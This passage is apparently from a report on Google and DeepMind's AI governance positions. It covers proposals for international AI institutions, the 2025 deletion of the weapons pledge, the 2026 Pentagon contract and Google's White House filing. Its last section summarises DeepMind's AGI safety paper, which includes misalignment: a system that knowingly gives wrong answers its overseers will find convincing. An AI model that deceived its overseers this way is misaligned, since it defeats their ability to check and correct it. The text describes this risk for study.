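Ho and colleagues attributed the idea of inspections to "some observers" and did not recommend it. They also warned that more intrusive monitoring would be harder to agree on.

Several of their other objections to this organisation still apply. Setting standards is slow compared with the pace of frontier AI. A leading model can be outdated and widely available a year later, so the organisation would have to keep redrawing the line between systems it controls and systems anyone may use. States might also refuse to join because they suspect others of cheating, or because inspectors could see their secrets.

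The paper suggested ways to deal with states that stay out. Members could refuse AI imports from countries without a certificate, as they refuse flights from places that fall short of aviation standards, or they could limit access to computing power to countries that take part. Friendly countries might also form "governance clubs", which would decide faster but might find it harder to enlist others later. Hassabis's proposal to the G7 three years later looks a lot like such a club.

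The Frontier AI Collaborative would acquire or develop advanced AI and distribute it to people whom commercial developers serve badly. Precedents include Gavi, which finances vaccines for poor countries, and the IAEA's bank of nuclear fuel. For Google, the Collaborative would mostly be a customer, since it could pay developers for access or fund new work. It would be a demanding customer, because the paper calls for fair prices and notes that companies often withhold deep access to their models. A more speculative idea is to offer access to the Collaborative's systems as a reward to countries that accept stricter rules.

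Poor countries would need education, infrastructure and local businesses able to use AI models, so a shortage of models might not be their main obstacle. The Collaborative could also spread dangerous technology, especially if it gave many governments general-purpose systems that are easy to copy. Ho and colleagues considered excluding states likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends, which would make the Collaborative less universal.

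The proposed AI Safety Project would bring leading researchers together on the scale of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, or ITER, the international fusion experiment. It would need a lot of computing power and access to AI companies' best models. Outsiders could run many safety tests through the interface that customers use, but to study a model's inner workings they would need its weights, the numbers produced by training, which a thief could copy. Google would therefore have to trust the project with some of its most valuable property, though perhaps not its newest models.

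The project could also draw safety researchers away from the companies that need them. Ho and colleagues thought safety work might be done best near the people building the models, and suggested joint appointments as a remedy. DeepMind's staff made a similar argument in August 2026 against Google's plan to move their responsibility team to global affairs.

None of the four proposals came with a draft law, a timetable or a request to a particular government. The paper did not argue that its way of grouping the functions was "the most promising". Much of it discussed why each institution might fail. Lobbyists seldom do this with their own proposals, which is a good reason to treat the paper as research.

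### The extinction statement and the CERN comparison

Six weeks before the paper came out, Hassabis signed a more famous statement that was only one sentence long. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and went on to compare the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety announced it in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), dated 30 May. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed.

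People from DeepMind and elsewhere in Google signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. They include DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and its chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, as well as James Manyika and Marian Croak, who led responsible AI work outside DeepMind. The displayed list of signatories does not include Walker or Sundar Pichai.

The statement mentions no institution, law, duty or deadline. The Center kept it short so that people who disagreed about remedies could still sign. Signing it therefore committed Google to very little, although the company would find it awkward to tell a regulator later that the worst risks were far-fetched.

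Hassabis got more specific that October, as Britain prepared to host its AI safety summit. He told the Guardian that oversight could begin with a body like the IPCC (Milmo, 2023, *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis*). The technology news site OODA Loop reproduced the next steps he wanted, which were an international "Cern for AI safety" and then maybe an equivalent "one day of the IAEA, which actually audits these things".

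The sequence matches three of the four models in the July paper. It also runs from the body that would require least of Google to the one that would require most, and Hassabis proposed the last of them, the auditor, for "one day." That order is defensible, because governments would find it much easier to agree on a scientific report than on inspections. But the audit was the only part that resembled a binding duty, and he didn't name a law to create it or a year by which it should exist.

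Hassabis did not originate the comparison with the IAEA. Ho and colleagues cited existing proposals for a global AI regulator, including an OpenAI post that Altman and two colleagues wrote earlier in 2023.

A later paper, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), describes one form such an agency might take. It would monitor and harmonise countries' own AI rules, and a state without certified rules could not import advanced chips. The agency's decisions could therefore determine where Google's chip and cloud businesses operated. Hassabis discussed neither this design nor its possible effect on Google.

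Hassabis's comparison with CERN has had two meanings. In 2023 he was talking about safety research, which would have left Google free to build Gemini as before. The other meaning is more ambitious, and Chatham House describes it as an international coalition for AI research inspired by CERN's scale and collaborative spirit. Hassabis seemed to have something like that in mind at Davos in January 2026, when Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate a pause in building bigger models if every other major company agreed to one.

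Asked a hypothetical question about supporting a pause if every competitor joined, Hassabis replied "I think so", according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), a blog post that quotes Robert Wright's newsletter. He said it was always his "dream" that people would collaborate scientifically as AGI came near. This resembles his old hope that one united team of scientists would complete AGI, except that no single company would own the laboratory. Google would lose its chance to build AGI first if it joined a project of that kind. But under the condition in the question, Google would have no duty to pause until every competitor joined.

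### Paris, London and New Delhi

In 2025 Hassabis put more emphasis on how hard cooperation had become. At the Paris summit in February, he told Axios (2025) that rules for AI had "to be international" and that the world seemed to find this very difficult. Axios noted that he had no specific plan. The United States and Britain had just refused to sign the summit's communiqué, which critics had already faulted for lacking enforceable commitments.

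Two months later, in TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025), Hassabis called for international standards on how developers build AI systems, what goals they give them and how people use them. Standards on goals would affect central parts of a laboratory's work. He did not say who should write the standards or whether a company could ignore them. In June, at the South by Southwest festival in London, he said that any meaningful effort needed international cooperation, which looked "quite difficult in today's geopolitical context", according to The Star's *Google Deepmind CEO says global AI cooperation ‘difficult’* (2025).

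Hassabis returned to safety standards on a Davos panel with Amodei on 20 January 2026. *The Day After AGI* (2026), Digital Watch's session report, says he stressed international cooperation on them and warned that a fragmented race raises the risks. Both men, who ran competing companies, would have liked more time, but neither offered to slow down alone.

At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi that February, Hassabis could address many governments that wanted more global oversight. He first appeared on 18 February at Google's own event, beside Pichai and Manyika. The transcript from The Singju Post (2026) mainly covers investment, training and partnerships in India, though Hassabis mentioned the risk that AI systems could escape their guardrails and the need to share the economic benefits widely.

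In his keynote the next day, Hassabis called international summits "critical" for dialogue and cooperation, and asked for good guardrails and monitoring systems. He proposed no institution, law or date for action, according to the full transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Demis Hassabis* (2026). The only timeframe he gave that suggested urgency was his forecast that AGI might arrive within five years. He also praised Google's partnership with the Indian conglomerate Reliance, so the speech was partly promotional.

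He told the BBC at the summit that the industry wanted "smart regulation" for "the real risks", according to The Daily Ittefaq's *Google AI boss for urgent research to tackle AI threats* (2026). He was speaking for the industry as well as himself, and a lobbyist could easily have used the same phrase. Almost any company can support "smart regulation", because it can say that the rules it dislikes aren't smart.

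At the same summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, rejected global governance of AI. If Hassabis had proposed an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency there, he would have publicly contradicted the American government. Nobody has shown that this is why he kept to general terms, and a fifteen-minute keynote leaves little room to design an institution.

### The G7 lunch at Evian

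On 17 June 2026 Hassabis, Altman and Amodei joined the G7 leaders for a working lunch in Évian-les-Bains, France. Reporters could not attend, but Axios' *New global order* (2026) confirmed key remarks. Hassabis said the world needed "a U.S.-led standards body" that would ideally cooperate closely with "the international democratic community". Altman called for an international forum to establish accepted testing standards and analyze risks impartially. Amodei urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter".

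These remarks overlap, but Altman's forum sounds more like a place for countries to meet, while Hassabis wanted a standards body with the United States in charge. Press accounts often treat the remarks as one proposal. None of the three named a law, an obligation on companies or a starting date in the remarks that Axios confirmed.

According to PYMNTS, a business news site, the executives proposed a coalition that would supervise access to the most powerful models and exclude China. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the United States could take a leading role in setting standards. Quartz (2026) reported that China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called on the same day for an AI cooperation organisation open to all countries.

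This was a large change from 2023, when Hassabis had wanted China at Britain's summit. He may have concluded that a group of democracies was the best he could get. The US government also had more power over the leading companies than any UN agency would, and had just used it. Five days before the lunch, American export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, took effect, and Anthropic withdrew both worldwide. After that, every company at the lunch had a reason to prefer agreed standards to sudden orders.

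The drawback of a US-led body is that it leaves out China, the country most likely to compete with American laboratories. Ho and colleagues had warned that a club might struggle to enlist other countries later. They also thought any regime should apply particularly to countries with firms at the frontier of AI, which include China.

Supporters of a standards body had a different complaint. *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), a commentary from the Washington research institute Brookings, called the proposal "obviously self-serving" because companies want one set of rules for one large market. It nonetheless recommended that the G7 accept, provided that governments and civil society take part and the standards are binding. Its main precedent was the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989 and which can blacklist countries that ignore its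 standards. Brookings discloses that Google is a donor.

FATF was also one of Ho and colleagues' models, so the idea of an enforceable version was not new to DeepMind. Hassabis's confirmed remarks at Evian don't include enforcement, though he may have wanted it and left it out of a short lunch speech.

Hassabis gave more detail in July, when he proposed a Standards Body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay on his personal Substack. He told Axios that he hoped to see it running "before year-end" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026), the first target date for any of his calls. By then Altman was asking for an AI agency like the one for atomic energy, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), and Hassabis had turned to an American financial regulator as his model.

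### Walker's view and the missing request

Walker told Kat Duffy, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, that he did not expect "one-size-fits-all rules or a single body that governs all AI". They spoke after a private discussion on the sidelines of the UN General Assembly. The interview, in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, seems to date from late 2023, since Walker referred to the newly launched Frontier Model Forum and to a European AI law still in progress.

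Walker preferred a hub-and-spoke model, in which the regulators for banking, health care and transport would each handle AI in their own field while a central organisation built up expertise. He wanted countries' approaches to be consistent, and hoped that "democratic nations will take the lead" in agreeing on basic norms. He cited the norms that genetics researchers set for themselves in the 1980s as a precedent. He did not mention an international inspector or any penalty for breaking the norms.

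Walker's position is compatible with Hassabis's, though it sounds like a rebuttal. Walker was talking about every use of AI, from Google Maps to medicine, whereas Hassabis's auditor would presumably monitor the most dangerous systems. Ho and colleagues also wanted their organisation to concentrate on those systems. Walker and Hassabis differ in emphasis, since Walker started from existing regulators and voluntary norms while Hassabis hoped for an eventual international auditing body. By 2026, Hassabis's position on the role of democracies had come close to what Walker had said in 2023.

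Google seems to have made no public filing asking a government to create any of these institutions. The closest is Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), which answered a letter from the British government. In it, DeepMind described its internal safety processes, acknowledged that it was still building or exploring some of them, and pointed to "a meaningful baseline for collective action across the industry". Hassabis discussed the IPCC, CERN and the IAEA with the Guardian that same autumn.

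The British letter was about company practices, so a plan for a new world body would have been an odd reply. Most company filings likewise respond to questions that governments choose, and Google's March 2025 submission to the White House was about American AI policy. The lack of a request for an international body is therefore weaker evidence of indifference than it first appears. Still, Google lobbies Congress every quarter on subjects it chooses, and it could have published a formal proposal for an international agency at any time after 2023 without waiting for a consultation.

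### Research, advocacy or company policy

The 2023 paper was research that DeepMind willingly publicised. Researchers from several institutions wrote it, and they made no request and stated their doubts openly. Walker is named in the acknowledgements, so it is unlikely that they worked without the global affairs office's knowledge, but this doesn't mean Google was calling for the four models they described.

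Hassabis's comparisons with CERN and the IAEA were personal advocacy. He spoke of what he would "like to see" and of his "dream", and neither idea appears in any known company filing. He seems to have been sincere, since he kept returning to international cooperation for years, including when political opinion had turned against it. But his remarks gave governments nothing to enforce against Google.

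The Evian proposal came closest to company policy. Hassabis made it to heads of government while running Google's AI laboratory, and Google published a white paper proposing an industry-funded regulator in the same month. Axios reported that he had also spent months briefing the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of other laboratories on his plan, which is more like lobbying than personal commentary. But he published the full version on his own Substack, so Google could benefit if governments liked the plan and still tell them that the details were his.

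## The 2025 removal of Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

Kent Walker, who heads the global affairs office, oversaw the creation of Google's 2018 AI Principles, which contained the pledge not to build AI for weapons or abusive surveillance. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis co-signed the February 2025 post that announced the principles' replacement. This history doesn't fit the idea that DeepMind's leaders hold Google back while the global affairs office pushes for looser rules.

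### The 2018 AI Principles

Google made the pledge under pressure from its own staff. It had developed AI to analyse drone footage for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme. Thousands of employees signed a petition against the work in April 2018, and dozens resigned the following month (Kelleher, 2018, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*). Sundar Pichai published the principles containing the pledge on 7 June.

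Google described its AI Principles as "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". The principles began with seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias and being accountable to people. They then listed applications that Google would not design or deploy, including weapons and some kinds of surveillance.

Google's pledge allowed some military work. Pichai wrote in the same document that the company would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. In 2021, with the pledge in force, Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud services to Israeli public bodies. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that neither company could deny service to particular parts of the government. Google has said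 that the work is not directed at sensitive military workloads involving weapons or intelligence, but it had limited means of ensuring this because it had given up the right to refuse a government customer.

The pledge did have some effect. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, former DeepMind safety researcher Alex Turner credits it with leading Google to drop a bid for a $10 billion contract in 2018.

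There is little public evidence of Walker's part. Duffy lists "responsible innovation" among Walker's responsibilities, but neither Duffy nor the biography that credits Walker with overseeing the principles describes which clauses he wanted. Because staff were resigning, he may have approved bans he would not otherwise have chosen, so his role in 2018 does not show that he argued for restraint within the company.

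### What Google deleted and what it kept

In 2025 Google replaced the objectives and the list with three broad principles on innovation, responsibility and collaboration. The right-hand column below comes from the new text, Google's *AI Principles*.

| Subject | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall harm | No technologies likely to cause overall harm. Where there is a material risk, go ahead only if the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks" | Develop and deploy AI where the likely benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks" |
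| Weapons | No weapons, and no other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly help to | No equivalent |
| Surveillance | No technologies for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | No equivalent, only a general commitment to privacy and security |
| International law and human rights | No technologies whose purpose "contravenes" widely accepted principles | Oversight, due diligence and feedback "to align with" those principles, as well as with user goals and social responsibility |
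| Human control | "Appropriate human direction and control" | "Appropriate human oversight" |

In its 2018 principles, Google already weighed benefits against risks, but only in its ban on technologies that cause harm in general. The other three bans had no such exception, so Google pledged not to build weapons whatever the benefits. In 2025, it removed those three bans but continued to weigh benefits against risks.

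Google kept the clause on international law but weakened it. The 2018 rule barred projects whose purpose broke widely accepted principles of human rights. Google now promises processes meant to align its AI with both those principles and what users want, and it does not specify which takes priority when the two conflict.

It is less clear how much the weapons ban would have stopped. Gemini writes emails and computer code, and Google could have argued that its "principal purpose" is not to injure anybody, even if an army also used it. But the ban also covered "implementation", and Google had promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons. Google would have found it very hard to keep the promise about deployment with a customer whose uses it could not see or veto.

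### The argument about democracies

Hassabis and James Manyika announced the change on 4 February 2025 in *Responsible AI*, a post on Google's blog that was mainly about the company's annual report on responsible AI. They also announced a new version of the Frontier Safety Framework, DeepMind's precautions for dangerous model capabilities, and then introduced the three new principles. They did not mention weapons or the deleted list.

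They argued, roughly, that AI had grown from a niche research subject into a general-purpose technology that billions of people use, and that companies no longer had to invent their own standards because the G7, the International Organization for Standardization and individual democracies had published frameworks. They also argued that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead, "guided by core values like freedom, equality, and respect for human rights". They concluded that companies and governments with those values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

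This is a reasonable case for doing some defence work, which the 2018 principles already allowed, but a poor one for deleting the surveillance clause. Surveillance that violates international norms is supposed to be part of what distinguishes authoritarian states from democracies, so a company could refuse to help with it and still want democracies to lead. Hassabis and Manyika could have argued that a fixed list of bans is too rigid for a fast-moving technology. They came close in writing that Google would keep adapting its approach, but they didn't apply this to the bans.

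They added that Google would consider whether a project needed "bespoke research and development" or relied on widely available general-purpose technology. Pichai had listed a similar factor in 2018, alongside the bans. Without the bans, this factor makes projects easier to approve, because a standard model sold to a defence ministry looks less troubling than a custom targeting system, even though the ministry might use the model for targeting.

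Three senators complained in a letter to Pichai that the post did not mention removing the commitments (Senator Markey's office, 2025). They asked whether Google was already developing weapons and why it had changed the policy. When the news agency AFP asked about the change, a Google spokesperson pointed to the same post (Fortune, 2025). The company was using it as the official explanation, although the post did not say what Google had deleted.

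### The objections and Hassabis's defence

Sarah Leah Whitson of Democracy for the Arab World Now, a human rights group, called Google a "corporate war machine", Common Dreams reported. EPIC, a civil liberties group, objected in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) that Google had broken its promise and replaced it with vague language. Critics also noted the timing, a few weeks after Pichai had attended Donald Trump's inauguration. Google had given $1 million to the inaugural committee.

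Parul Koul, a software engineer and president of the Alphabet Workers Union, was among the employees who voiced concern, according to WLS-AM. Others posted jokes on an internal message board, including one that showed Pichai searching for how to become a weapons contractor (*Google's AI Ethics Shift Sparks Employee Backlash Over Weapons Development*). Walker, who had overseen the bans, defended their removal at a staff meeting that also covered Google's diversity policies. HR Grapevine (2025) quotes him as saying that "a lot has changed since 2018" and that it was good for society for Google to have a role in "those conversations".

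Hassabis defended the removal in public the same week, at the AI summit in Paris. "Our values and our intent has not changed," he said in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). He said the policy changed because Western democratic values were under threat and large language models had become a commodity that many companies could supply. He also said he still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human control.

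In the same interviews, Hassabis told Axios that AI would become harder to keep safe as its development became more of a race. His post with Manyika had cited that race as a reason to loosen Google's limits. The two views are compatible if he thinks democracies have to compete in a race they would rather avoid, but in that case Google's decision was also part of the race.

In April 2025 Perrigo asked Hassabis whether he had compromised on military use for the chance to build AGI. Hassabis denied it. "Nothing's changed about our principles," he said, because Google had always required the benefits to substantially outweigh the risk of harm. He thought Google had a moral duty to help the West with cyber defence and biosecurity, where he considered the company the best in the world.

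He was right that the weighing was not new, but something had still changed. Turner reasonably objected that a rule is a principle only if it binds you in advance, even when breaking it later looks worthwhile. If the Pentagon can get much the same model elsewhere, as the argument about commodity models holds, Google prevents little harm by refusing, but the country also loses little.

### The Pentagon agreement of April 2026

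Hassabis told DeepMind staff in January 2026 that the company was "leaning more" into defence and national security work, Claw Times reported, relaying Business Insider's account of a recording. Tom Lue, who heads DeepMind's policy team, answered employees alongside him. Lue defended the 2025 test, saying that the "north star" was whether the benefits substantially exceeded the risks and that Google had a "robust process" for checking such work against its principles.

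The Pentagon wanted AI companies to accept any lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused because it wanted to keep its bans on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and told the military and its contractors to stop using its products. Anthropic challenged the label in court. Turner sent several memos to Google's legal department, which is part of Walker's organisation, urging it to file a brief supporting Anthropic. Google did not file one, although Microsoft did.

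Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms. It would have ruled out autonomous targeting without human control and the untargeted profiling of people, while allowing uses such as missile defence. A review body under Google's chief scientist would have advised on contracts. Pichai could have overruled the body, but the company would have had to disclose any such decision to its AI staff in a yearly report.

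On 1 April Turner sent the proposal directly to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior people in DeepMind's policy group evaluate it. They referred him to their staff, who seemed keen but warned that an answer would take months. When he pressed the two senior people for a decision, they did not reply. This is only Turner's account, and he allows that there may have been a legitimate complication, but it is the most detailed public description of how DeepMind handled a proposal on military use. The policy team let the proposal stall, with no known veto from Walker's office.

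Google signed the deal on 27 April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The company told Bloomberg that it had amended an existing contract and would give the Pentagon access to its models through an API, an interface that lets other software use them. On 1 May the Pentagon named Google as one of eight companies with agreements covering classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

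The contract allows any lawful government purpose. Its clauses on mass surveillance in the US and on autonomous weapons without proper human oversight use the phrases "not intended for" and "should not be used for". Experts told Nolan that this wording places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, added that Google has to remove any safeguard in the model that blocks something lawful the government wants to do. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a research professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, called the terms "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence, though OpenAI has published only part of its contract.

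Semafor's *Google staff protest AI-Pentagon deal* (2026) reports that Google had included conditions on weapons and surveillance in its proposed deal. Either the Pentagon refused to be bound by them or Google never pressed for binding terms. Google had a strong reason not to press, because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

Legal experts told Nolan that American agencies can lawfully buy personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI, which in practice amounts to mass surveillance. The deleted surveillance clause in the 2018 principles would have required Google to ask whether such a project violated international norms, but the contract requires only that the project be legal.

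### Walker's memo and the resignations

On the day Google signed, more than 600 employees published a letter asking Pichai to refuse. They came from DeepMind, Google Cloud and other divisions and included over 20 directors and vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). They wrote that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes" (Bloomberg, *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work*, 2026). They argued that rejecting all classified work was the only way to guarantee that Google would not become associated with such harms.

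Walker answered them the next day in an internal memo. He wrote that Google had "proudly worked with defense departments" but did not directly confirm the contract, according to Miller (2026) in *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest*. He also argued that staying engaged with governments would "help democracies benefit from responsible technologies", according to a Financial Times report cited in *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations*. Hassabis and Manyika had made nearly the same argument fourteen months earlier.

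A DeepMind researcher complained to Nolan that many colleagues didn't know about the deal, and that it felt as if Google had done it "in the dark". The same researcher estimated that the letter had around a thousand signatures by early May, but Google did not give way as it had over Maven. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened staff and that Google had since shut down many of the internal mailing lists they had used to organise. Google's rivals had signed similar agreements, which made the usual threat to leave for a more principled employer less persuasive.

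Google stopped bidding for one military drone contract, and Turner accepted this as evidence that the company's ethics review sometimes works. But he thought it offered little reassurance about the classified agreement, because a reviewer can't weigh the benefits and harms of uses that the Pentagon never discloses.

Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer in London who worked on making electricity grids more efficient, resigned in October 2026. She had stopped working in April after news of the Pentagon deal, using sick leave and holiday (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). According to The Next Web, she had earlier signed the staff letter and complained that the main response to employees' worries was to encourage them to trust the leadership. The BBC spoke to several other DeepMind workers who had recently resigned or were about to (Slashdot, 2026,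 *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military*). In November, Breese credited Liguori with helping to force Google to back down from gagging former staff, but she won no change to the Pentagon contract.

### What Hassabis's signature shows

Hassabis may have signed the 2025 post because he agreed with it. He may have been accepting a decision that Pichai had already made, or Google may have wanted the post to carry the reputation of a Nobel laureate who worries about AI's dangers. More than one of these could be true.

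The best evidence that he agreed with the change is that he kept defending it, in Paris, to TIME and, almost a year later, to his own staff, when he said he was "very comfortable" with the company's approach. He also made arguments that weren't in the post, about commodity models and a moral duty to help with cyber defence. An executive who was only lending his name would normally stay closer to the agreed text. He probably did believe in working with democratic governments. That doesn't mean he wanted every consequence, and the 2026 contract is hard to reconcile with the public pledge he signed in 2018 not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

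Hassabis may have accepted the change reluctantly, given his history. He had made a ban on military use a condition of selling DeepMind, and he had lost a long fight with Google over independent oversight. The 2018 principles also covered the whole company and were issued under Pichai's name, so Hassabis could hardly have rewritten them alone. But nobody has reported that he objected to the deletions.

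It certainly helped Google that a scientist and an executive responsible for AI's effects on society signed the post, rather than the company's chief lawyer and chief executive. Google may not have chosen them for that reason, though, because both men were natural signatories. Hassabis ran the laboratory that builds the models, and the post accompanied a report on responsible AI.

The evidence rules out the idea that DeepMind's leaders stood apart while lobbyists removed the limits. It does not show whether Hassabis supported the change or argued against it in private, lost, and then defended it out of loyalty, since he would have said the same things in public either way. Drafts of the post might settle the question, as might the minutes of the AI Responsibility Council that Walker came to chair, if they recorded whether Hassabis proposed deleting the weapons clause or tried to keep it.

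## The March 2025 filing to the White House and DeepMind's safety paper

On 13 March 2025, five weeks after Demis Hassabis and James Manyika announced the new AI Principles, Google told the White House in a filing that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI. Kent Walker announced the filing. On 2 April, DeepMind published a 145-page paper on how AGI could seriously harm humanity and what its developers could do about it. Comparing the two documents is a good way to check whether Google's researchers and its government affairs staff were giving different advice.

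The White House had asked the public for ideas for an AI Action Plan. It wanted to strengthen America's position in AI and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from holding back companies, according to a statement quoted in Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*. The consultation closed on 15 March, and NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, has published 10,068 responses.

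Companies already knew what the administration thought about safety. In Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance had said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Google quoted the same speech in its filing and its blog announcement, but chose Vance's more cheerful advice to "catch lightning in a bottle".

### Rules Google wanted removed or blocked

Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) is 12 pages long and has no named author. Google's best-known request was that the federal government preempt state laws that "affect frontier AI models". Google called this a federal prerogative and wanted a single national framework for those models, focused on national security. It listed no duties that the framework should place on developers. The word "affect" is broad, since a state law on chatbots or consumer fraud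 could affect a frontier model as much as a law on catastrophic risk. Google also wanted a national approach to privacy law.

On liability, Google argued that whoever has the most control over a step in an AI system's life should be responsible for that step. It said a model's developer often has "little to no visibility or control" over what a deployer (a business that builds the model into its own service) does with it. Google therefore wanted developers to give deployers documentation, but not to "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users".

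Google opposed mandatory disclosures that would reveal trade secrets, help competitors copy a product or show adversaries how to get around a model's protections. It preferred the model cards and technical reports that companies already publish voluntarily about their models. The security argument has some merit, because a detailed account of a safeguard's weaknesses would help an attacker. But a company can give a regulator that information in confidence, an option Google did not discuss.

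Google also wanted Washington to stop foreign governments from demanding "duplicative pre-deployment testing" before a model could enter their markets. It argued that governments should generally not impose "regulatory checkpoints" on the development of underlying models. That principle would rule out requiring a licence to train a model, and probably most compulsory tests before a developer finishes one.

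Google wanted to protect copyright exceptions it already relied on, such as fair use, so that developers could train models on publicly available works without negotiating with each owner. It said this would not significantly affect rightsholders. Platformer reported that more than 400 Hollywood figures disagreed in their own filing and asked AI companies to negotiate licences as other industries do. Google sought a similar exemption from privacy law for publicly available information.

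The export rule Google disliked was the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, which capped the number of advanced chips that most countries could import. Google supported the rule's security goals but said it put "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud providers, which include Google. It promised a fuller analysis by 15 May. Meyer (2025) found in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* that OpenAI and Microsoft wanted more countries exempted from the caps, while Anthropic wanted tighter limits on countries that were not exempt.

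### What Google asked the government to do

Google's first requests for action concerned energy. It cited a projection that global power demand from data centres would rise by nearly 40 gigawatts between 2024 and 2026, and said that America's grid and permitting system looked inadequate. It wanted faster approval of transmission lines and public help in reducing the risk of investing in new power generation. OpenAI and Anthropic also asked for easier permits for transmission lines, according to Meyer.

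The other requests were mostly typical of a large technology company. Google wanted more research funding, better access to computing power for scientists, AI skills training, and easier immigration for experts. It asked the government to give the export control agency more resources and to make it easier to challenge weak AI patents. It also recommended keeping existing rules on how national security agencies manage the risks of their own AI.

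Google did ask policymakers to "mandate" open data standards across all government cloud contracts, and it criticised "legacy vendors" whose licensing and bundling practices it considered anticompetitive. Microsoft was probably the main target. Google was evidently willing to support binding rules when they would help it win customers.

On frontier AI, Google asked for more government involvement than its complaint about excessive attention to risk might suggest. It cited "progress toward Artificial General Intelligence" as a reason for new federal efforts. The administration should identify which capabilities could threaten national security and develop safeguards with industry. The Commerce Department and its standards agency, NIST, should:

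- create voluntary tests for the major risks
- write guidelines on security and on responsible scaling, which means adding precautions as models become more capable
- research safety benchmarks and protections, such as ways to make models harder to tamper with
- help build a private industry of AI evaluators.

Google also wanted the United States to agree with allied countries on risk thresholds and security protocols for frontier models. As part of this, it proposed "home government" testing, with the slogan "test once, run everywhere". A developer would work with its own government on a narrow set of tests for dangerous capabilities, and other countries would accept the results instead of running their own tests.

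Meyer understood this as a norm under which only a company's home government could examine its models in depth. Google's wording was slightly softer, since other governments could presumably still run tests as long as they didn't make them a condition of entering the market. The proposal is awkward for DeepMind, which is based in London but has an American parent. Google did not say whether Britain could count as a home government for Gemini, but in a filing to the White House it almost certainly meant the United States.

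If Congress had enacted these requests as written, the states would have immediately lost their power over frontier models, while the federal tests replacing state rules would have been voluntary. Google left room for a national framework with binding duties but didn't ask for any. This is the weakest part of the filing, because the case for having the federal government regulate instead of California depends on the federal government imposing some rules.

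The White House gave Google part of what it wanted. The July 2025 Action Plan used federal AI funding as leverage against states with rules the White House considered too burdensome, according to *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*. This fell well short of preemption, because states that did not need the money could still pass such laws.

### DeepMind's four kinds of risk

The paper's thirty authors include Shane Legg, Alex Turner, Sebastien Krier of DeepMind's policy team, and Lewis Ho and Allan Dafoe, who had co-written the 2023 paper on international institutions. Hassabis and Walker are not among them.

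Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, limited themselves to severe harm, meaning incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". A fatal crash by a driverless car would not count. For illustration, they imagined a system that matches or beats 99 per cent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they thought it plausible that someone would build such powerful AI by 2030. They divided the risks by what drives them, because a safeguard against a terrorist may do nothing about a faulty model:

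- Misuse is when a user deliberately gets an AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes, for instance by having it help with a cyberattack on a power grid.
- Misalignment is when the system itself knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. It might give answers that it knows are wrong but that its human overseers will find convincing.
- Mistakes are cases in which the system doesn't know that its actions will do harm. An AI running a power grid might overload a line because nobody told it that the line needed maintenance.
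- Structural risks come from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, when changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm. One example is a society that gradually hands its political and economic decisions to AI and loses control of them.

The rest of the paper mostly deals with misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues expected ordinary safety engineering to catch most mistakes before they became severe, and thought structural risks often need new norms or institutions that a developer can't create alone.

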